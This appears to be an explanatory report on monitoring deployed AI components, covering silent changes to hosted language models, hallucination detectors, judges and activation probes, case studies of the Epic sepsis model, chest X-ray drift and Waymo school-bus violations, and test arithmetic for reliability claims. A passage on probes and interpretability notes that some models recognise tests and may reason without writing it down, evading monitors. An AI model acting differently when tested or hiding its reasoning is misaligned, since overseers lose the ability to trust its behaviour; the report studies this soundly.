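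Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always answered "prime" would score only 50%, so GPT-4's March result was better than the objection implied. Differences in the composite numbers used probably explain much of the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30.

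The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, so the newer version had mostly stopped following that instruction. Without the instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%, which supports the view that most of the drop was a change in behaviour. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a change in behaviour can also break a product. If the hospital's software expects a plain letter and the model begins to add comments, it doesn't help that the model could still write a plain one.

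The hospital therefore needs a test that covers the range of its real cases. It should compare results case by case, because the average stays the same if 15 letters get worse and 15 others get better. It also needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study, the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If 5% of the hospital's 300 results normally change between runs, it should expect about 15 changes, and 45 would be a strong sign that the model is different.

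Several separate measures work better than one score. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measured bias of a hosted model had halved while a related one had stayed the same, although the model's name had not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude models in which database and login code stayed stable between versions, while tasks with strictly formatted data often failed. One database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the model had silently changed, but a single failure could equally be ordinary variation.

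### Detecting a changed model

Rerunning a test is expensive if people have to grade the results. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found a way to detect a changed model without grading anything, which they call model equality testing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two distributions of answers. One comes from a reference, such as the original weights or the same service at an earlier date, and the other from the service under test. It works like this:

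1. Choose about 25 prompts that represent the task.
2. Collect about 10 answers to each from the reference and 10 from the service.
3. Score each pair of answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate MMD from these scores and get a p-value by shuffling.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, and the test checks whether shuffling the answers between the two groups often gives a result that large.

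In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected a model fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning for one task evidently affects answers on other tasks, so a test can detect a change without targeting it.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say that no provider received the results before publication. Passing is fairly weak evidence that a model is unchanged, because the researchers had to compare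 characters instead of tokens, which made the test less sensitive.

A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Chauvin and colleagues made the comparison cheap enough to run every hour. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (logprobs) of the likeliest tokens. For each token i they average the logprob before and after a possible change, a_i and a′_i, and compute the mean difference over n tokens:

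S = (1/n) Σ_i | a_i − a′_i |

They compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of them changed by only a single step of fine-tuning.

| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or about one change per endpoint every 14 months. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Two providers declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The true number may well be higher than 37, because the researchers flagged a change only when S was far above its usual level for that endpoint and also exceeded 1, which means that token probabilities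 had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They also compared each 24 hours with the previous 24, so they could have missed gradual changes.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned logprobs. For the rest, a user has to compare the output text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this continuously and found large differences in stability between providers offering a model under the same name.

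None of these tests shows whether the hospital's letters have got worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs to trigger a fuller investigation. The hospital could send its "x" every hour, rerun the 300 reports when the alarm goes off, and still rerun them occasionally without an alarm. Some model changes matter a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

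### Agreement among repeated answers

Even a model that hasn't changed makes mistakes, and the hospital wants to catch them in individual letters. One sign of a mistake is that the model's answer changes when it is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked which protein a cancer drug targets and sometimes names the right variant, sometimes a wrong one.

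Comparing the wording would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The researchers therefore collect ten answers and use a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the result is 0. If five have one meaning, three another and two a third, the result is about 1.03. For a longer text such as a letter, the method splits the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and puts those questions back to the model.

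Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. A simplified version needs only black-box access. The method can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one case it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm.

Semantic entropy measures how much answers vary in meaning, so it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which five wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, the same as five right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors by asking each question 15 more times and keeping the wrong answers that never changed in meaning. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and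 0.54. It can do worse than guessing because correct answers sometimes vary, which makes them look less reliable than errors that stay the same.

Consistent errors may also make up a growing share of the total. Tan and colleagues tested models of increasing size and found that varying errors became much rarer, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Training a model to follow instructions can contribute to this shift. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after such training. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common, and 68% of them recurred identically in ten further attempts.

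Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before this training and 0.51 after it. The 0.51 is unlikely to hold for ordinary questions, since Farquhar and colleagues got about 0.79 with models that had already been trained this way. Huang and colleagues drew their repeated answers from the high-confidence errors, which probably explains the gap. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

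### Judges and probes

A second language model acting as a judge can look for consistent errors, which repetition doesn't reveal. The hospital could give it the report and the letter and ask whether the letter leaves out a finding. This works with black-box access and can help if the two models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions that one model consistently got wrong and found that a larger model from another developer consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

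A probe is a small classifier that works on the model's internal signals. In its simplest form, it takes the activations h at one layer and calculates the probability of an error as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where engineers learn the numbers w and b from answers they have labelled right or wrong. A probe costs very little to run, but it needs access that a customer of a hosted model rarely has.

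Tan and colleagues trained probes on either science questions or trivia, then tested each probe on both the familiar set and the unfamiliar one. They also tried a two-model probe, which also uses the activations of a second model that has read the same answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models and both sets of questions, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
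|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, familiar questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, unfamiliar questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Two-model probe, familiar questions | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Two-model probe, unfamiliar questions | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On unfamiliar questions, the ordinary probe did slightly worse on varying errors and much more so on consistent ones, but the second model more than made up for the loss. The shift was mild, though, because both sets consist of short factual questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models struggled with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

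A probe's performance on unfamiliar data depends heavily on its training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on artificial examples. It tested probes on 14 sets of conversations they had not been trained on. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 reduced AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful replies or high-stakes situations, but by up to 0.21 for probes that check whether a model followed instructions. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also found that more training data narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings. That paper ran text from other models through a small open model and applied the probe to that model, which suggests a way to use probes when the monitored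 model is closed.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could make an agent less successful when the monitor's warnings triggered interventions. The paper also treats model updates as a separate problem, because a probe learned from one version's activations may not fit the next. A hospital that relied on a provider's probe would need to know that the provider had retested it after every update.

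*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes on an open Google model recognised unsafe content better than three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini). The paper calls the comparison preliminary, and the judges are weak by late-2026 standards. The comparison also favours probes if the test cases resemble the probes' training data, as is usual.

Judges may work better when the inputs change, provided their training isn't too narrow. In agent failure attribution, specially trained judges lost far more accuracy on Xu and Gao's altered logs than general-purpose judges did.

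The model used as a judge can also change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge an agent that adapts to its judge's preferences. In May 2026 the judge strongly influenced the agent in all eight runs, but in June, with the same procedure and model name, it had no influence in any run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. A software fault could also produce results of exactly zero in every run. In either case, a hospital should rerun a fixed test on its judge as well as on the model that writes the letters.

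Judges can read only what a model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that this text will reveal less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Probes avoid this problem, but each detects only what its developers trained it to detect.

In a newer approach, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 when examined with this method, show signs of recognising tests, so their behaviour in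 a test may not represent their behaviour in use.

According to Lindsey, the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

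## What has monitoring caught and missed in hospitals and on roads?

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on changes they had chosen or created themselves. Evidence from components in everyday use is scarcer. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where a diagnosis eventually shows whether a prediction was right, and from driverless cars, whose mistakes other people can film.

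### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). The model had an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, describes as far below what Epic had advertised. Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), independent tests produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

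One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises after the order. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this problem and lets each hospital adjust the model using its own past records.

The largest test of the new version is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. For each health system, they picked the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

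| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Epic's own tests of the new version had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time were roughly right.

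The alerts are still a burden. About 41 of 1,000 visits at Michigan involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of those patients and missed 16, and it also flagged about 163 patients who didn't have sepsis. The figures in the last column of the table are worse because they count every score above the threshold, and the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

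The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. That count is harsh, since a prediction for these patients would have given doctors less than an hour's warning.

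The thresholds show why a hospital has to run its own test. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have learned this from Emory's results.

The alerts could affect which patients this study counted as having sepsis. A patient counted only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, so it can help create the diagnosis it is scored against. The study did not count an untreated patient with sepsis as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that the alerts added few diagnoses. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

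The original version stayed in use despite its poor results. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Sepsis researchers checked predictions against outcomes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared that approach with monitoring the data itself. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

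The researchers then replayed the arrival of COVID-19. They repeatedly drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, and compared the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their most sensitive monitor combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs.

The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Part of the delay arose because the method needed 500 images, which sometimes took longer to collect because fewer people visited the hospital for other reasons during the pandemic. The researchers ran many tests at the 5% level without correcting for their number, so some false alarms were to be expected.

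One reason AUROC can stay level when the patient mix changes is that it doesn't depend on how common a disease is. The hazy patch therefore has the same AUROC at hospitals A and B, although it is a much weaker sign of pneumonia at B.

Averaging can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues altered the share of patients from each hospital site, the scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more.

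Third, the hospital may check the wrong sample. Suppose a component is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women and measures an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses to 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but a hospital that keeps checking the same sample mix will still measure 9.2%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example, although their totals don't follow from the error rates they state. With a monitor on the incoming data, the hospital would see that its sample no longer matched its patients.

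The AUROC may also have stayed level because the classifier still worked. COVID-19 often appears on an X-ray as cloudy patches in the lungs, which a classifier can detect without identifying the disease that caused them. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data has changed, but a hospital mostly needs to know whether changed data means lower accuracy, and the COVID-19 alarm came without any measured drop. Kore and colleagues recommend using such alarms to decide when to pay for a proper check against correct answers. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026) also separates changes that a monitor can detect from changes that do harm, and notes that under current guidance, hospitals should decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm.

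The monitor also detected some changes much more easily than others. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the new batch with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%. This may be partly because young patients made up only 6% of the total, so replacing 5% nearly doubled their share, while older patients already made up 62%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the monitor detected extra inpatients, the largest group, more easily than extra outpatients.

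Smaller batches made detection harder still. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected extra male patients once their images replaced 40% of the batch, but with 500 images it never detected them. Hospital B, which takes 1,000 X-rays a month, would need four months to collect 4,000.

### How many hospitals check

Some models perform consistently after deployment, but a hospital can only find out whether its own model does by checking. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 for 19 weeks after deployment. Its typical AUROC, around 0.70, was stable but mediocre. In D3M's test on records from seven hospitals, a network trained on older records also did about as well on later patients.

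The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about this every year. It asks what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, report the results for hospitals that use such models:

| Hospitals that did this for all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
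|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after launch | not asked | 58.1% |

Including hospitals that checked only a few of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. The figures come from hospitals' own reports, and the survey doesn't show how thorough the checks were or what they found. Either a single test in the first week or a monthly review could count as evaluation after launch.

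Hospitals seem to know less than they did about where their models came from. The share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals would not know whom to call if a model failed. About three quarters of hospitals also said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating models.

Rural hospitals and those in poorer areas were less likely to test their models in 2023, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Their patients may also differ most from those at the large centres that publish evaluations.

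The 2024 figures predate the rapid spread of generative AI in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was to write notes from recordings of patients' appointments. An AUROC can't measure the quality of a note, so a hospital that has learned to check a sepsis model still needs other methods to check these notes.

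### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. Michigan Public (2025) reports that WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo passing a school bus that month.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), cites media reports as the reason and lists a single incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been others.

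Waymo gave its own account in December, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its cars had long had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule relied on predictions of what other road users would do, and a software release dated 20 August changed those predictions but not the rule. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. As in the Tempe crash, the problem was in how prediction and planning worked together.

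The report's chronology shows what the company's monitoring detected:

- **Mid-September:** Waymo deployed the release widely.
- **22 September:** Field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too soon. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses and found the cause.
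- **30 October:** A safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall.

Waymo's monitoring therefore recorded an early case within about a week of the wide release, but took longer to reveal the pattern. The report doesn't give the day in October when engineers found the cause, so they may have found it before or after NHTSA opened its investigation. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

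The school district in Austin, Texas, had separate evidence from cameras it put on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's software flags possible violations, the contractor's staff review the footage, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. The district's recordings of Waymo violations went back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. These dates suggest that some violations came before the release that Waymo blamed and had other causes.

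### Whether the fix held

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations. Some may have involved cars that didn't yet have the update, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children board and leave buses, and that the company refused.

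The January violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. The NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), report that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and then sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented this, because the software had detected that it needed help and the worker gave the wrong answer.

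In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

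The update didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over the longer period. To measure the change, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

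With the same number, we could compare Waymo with human drivers. An Austin police official pointed out that about 98% of drivers who receive a citation don't get a second one that term, while Waymo received 24. But one driver meets few school buses, and Waymo says its cars meet thousands every week across the country. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

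### Who noticed, how and how soon

| Case | Who detected it | Signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Epic sepsis model | Independent researchers | Scores compared with later diagnoses | 3 years from release to publication | New version in 2022; many hospitals kept the old one |
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | Researchers, using past data | Changed images and outputs | Some time after the first wave began | None, because the study was retrospective |
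| Waymo's August release | Waymo, a television station and school districts | Rate of passing buses; video | About a week to the first known case, several weeks to the cause | Software update, then a recall |
| Waymo after the update | Austin school district | Bus cameras | Under a month | Joint testing before the later violations; two further federal inquiries |

People found the sepsis and school bus failures by comparing what the component did with what it should have done. They could do this because someone had a record of the right answer, such as a diagnosis or a video of an extended stop arm. In Austin, that record also came from outside the company, so the school district could dispute Waymo's statement that the problem was fixed. Tests for changed inputs played no recorded part in detecting either failure.

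The responses differed partly because of who controlled the software. Waymo owned all the affected cars and updated them in 12 days. Each of Epic's customers had to decide whether to change models, and a hospital that had never tested the old model had little reason to hurry.

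## What must a test show before anyone can be held to account?

Austin's school district could judge Waymo's cars against a clear legal rule about stopped school buses. Most claims about learned components are vaguer. If a supplier says only that its detector is robust, no test result can prove it wrong, so a customer or a court has nothing to hold the supplier to.

### A claim that can fail

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that a particular system, model or component will behave acceptably under stated conditions, judged by stated criteria. Evidence that a system handles one kind of change doesn't show that it handles another, so a classifier that copes with noisy images may still fail on images taken in fog.

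Take the component that finds the lungs in hospital B's X-rays and crops the image for the classifier. "The lung detector is robust" could become:

> Version 2.1 of the lung detector cuts off part of a lung in fewer than 1 in 10,000 front-view chest X-rays of standing adults taken on hospital B's scanners, with 95% confidence.

Each part rules out an excuse. Without the version, the supplier can blame an update. Without the conditions, it can say that the patient was lying down. Without a definition of the error, it can say that a missing corner doesn't count. Without a rate, it can say that no system is perfect. Without a confidence level, it could offer ten images without errors as proof.

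Engineers can measure a failure rate, but they can't decide which rate is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) therefore propose that a public authority set the acceptable rate and the range of inputs before anyone runs a test. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for getting around.

To support the claim about the lung detector, the supplier needs:

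- test images that represent the ones hospital B takes, with correct answers from people and not from the supplier's own software
- a separate set of deliberately unfamiliar images, such as children and side views, to show whether a monitor rejects them
- results for each scanner, age group and other condition that could matter, as well as the total
- thresholds, pass marks and a number of tests, all fixed in advance
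- logs of the inputs, outputs, versions and settings, so that someone else can check the result
- a named person who must act if the detector fails, and who has the power to withdraw it.

The failure rate should exclude the results on unfamiliar images, because the share of such images in the test reflects the supplier's choices rather than how often they appear at the hospital.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

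Suppose the detector fails on a share p of images. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the number of tests needed, n, is roughly 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is under 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

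Hospital B takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, so it would need two and a half years to collect 30,000. A single failure would make the test even longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how much longer for a simulated walking robot that must be shown, with 90% confidence, to fail in under 5% of runs. The last column of the table gives the results of the same method for the lung detector.

| Failures observed | Tests needed for under 5%, 90% confidence | Tests needed for under 1 in 10,000, 95% confidence |
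|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 77 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 105 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 132 | 77,500 |

The supplier has to choose a row before testing. If it plans 30,000 tests but allows itself to continue to 47,400 after one failure, a detector that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 images has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the two points, rather than 5%. A good detector can also fail the test. One that fails on only 1 image in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

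Testing many versions makes it more likely that an unacceptable one will pass by luck. If a supplier tests 20 such versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Choosing a threshold after the test can have a similar effect. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. They set the threshold after the test, just above the highest age that the software gave anyone under 18, so it was bound to pass. They warn that this can make the software look too reliable. The formula still holds with a random sample and this one rule, but it fails if a supplier can pick whichever rule gives the best result.

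The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and a component fails once in 500 tests. If the auditor presumes that the component meets the limit, it passes, because a component exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 500 tests 39% of the time. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't, it fails, because even with no failures the supplier would need about 3,000 tests to show that it does. A rule that requires "statistically significant" results without naming the presumption therefore doesn't determine whether this component passes.

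All these numbers assume independent tests. If 30,000 video frames come from 100 landings, and the frames from each landing succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests and the upper bound is 3%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a safety system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method accounts for doubt about independence and gives a more cautious bound.

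### When the tolerated rate is tiny

Random testing quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this with AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a language model answers none of them. That result is strong evidence that the model would answer 0.5% of such requests rather than 1%, favouring the lower rate by about 14 to 1. But it favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is nearly worthless as evidence.

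A targeted attack can provide more evidence from fewer attempts. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. But an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both models can't distinguish them, so its failure provides no evidence of safety. A targeted attack also doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the problem.

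Another way to avoid enormous tests is to make an assumption about rare cases. Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which works like this:

1. Add many small random disturbances to an image, such as noise.
2. Record the component's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer crosses a chosen confidence threshold.

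RoMA requires only a model's outputs, including confidence scores, and can estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in the test. That estimate depends on the far end of the bell curve, where there is little or no data to check it. In one comparison with exact counts, RoMA was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is very accurate for a success rate of about 94% but far too imprecise to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

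Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as their example and borrow its failure limit, one in a billion, from aviation. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this limit would take about 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, which they suggest for planning the test, would require about 2 billion billion. They also treat a limit per hour as a probability per disturbed image, without converting it. They call the example a proof of concept, and it includes no measured failure rate. Their procedure starts only from images that the component already classifies correctly, so even a perfect score would not cover its mistakes on undisturbed images. Their proposal to set the limit before testing is sound, but the example doesn't show that anyone could verify this limit.

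### Cases that the test left out

The bound covers only the kinds of case included in the test, however many tests the detector passes. Suppose 1% of hospital B's patients have a pacemaker, and the supplier's 30,000 images include none. The detector could fail on all of these patients and still pass every test, even if the supplier added another 30,000 images from the same collection. Its true failure rate at hospital B would then be about 1%, a hundred times the limit.

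If about 1% of the hospital's own images show a pacemaker, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30,000 should include about 300. If the detector handled all 300 pacemaker images correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate for these patients below 1%, with 95% confidence. That is much weaker than the claim for patients as a whole, so each subgroup needs its own bound. Alternatively, the supplier can exclude patients with pacemakers from the conditions of use, but then something has to stop their images from reaching the detector.

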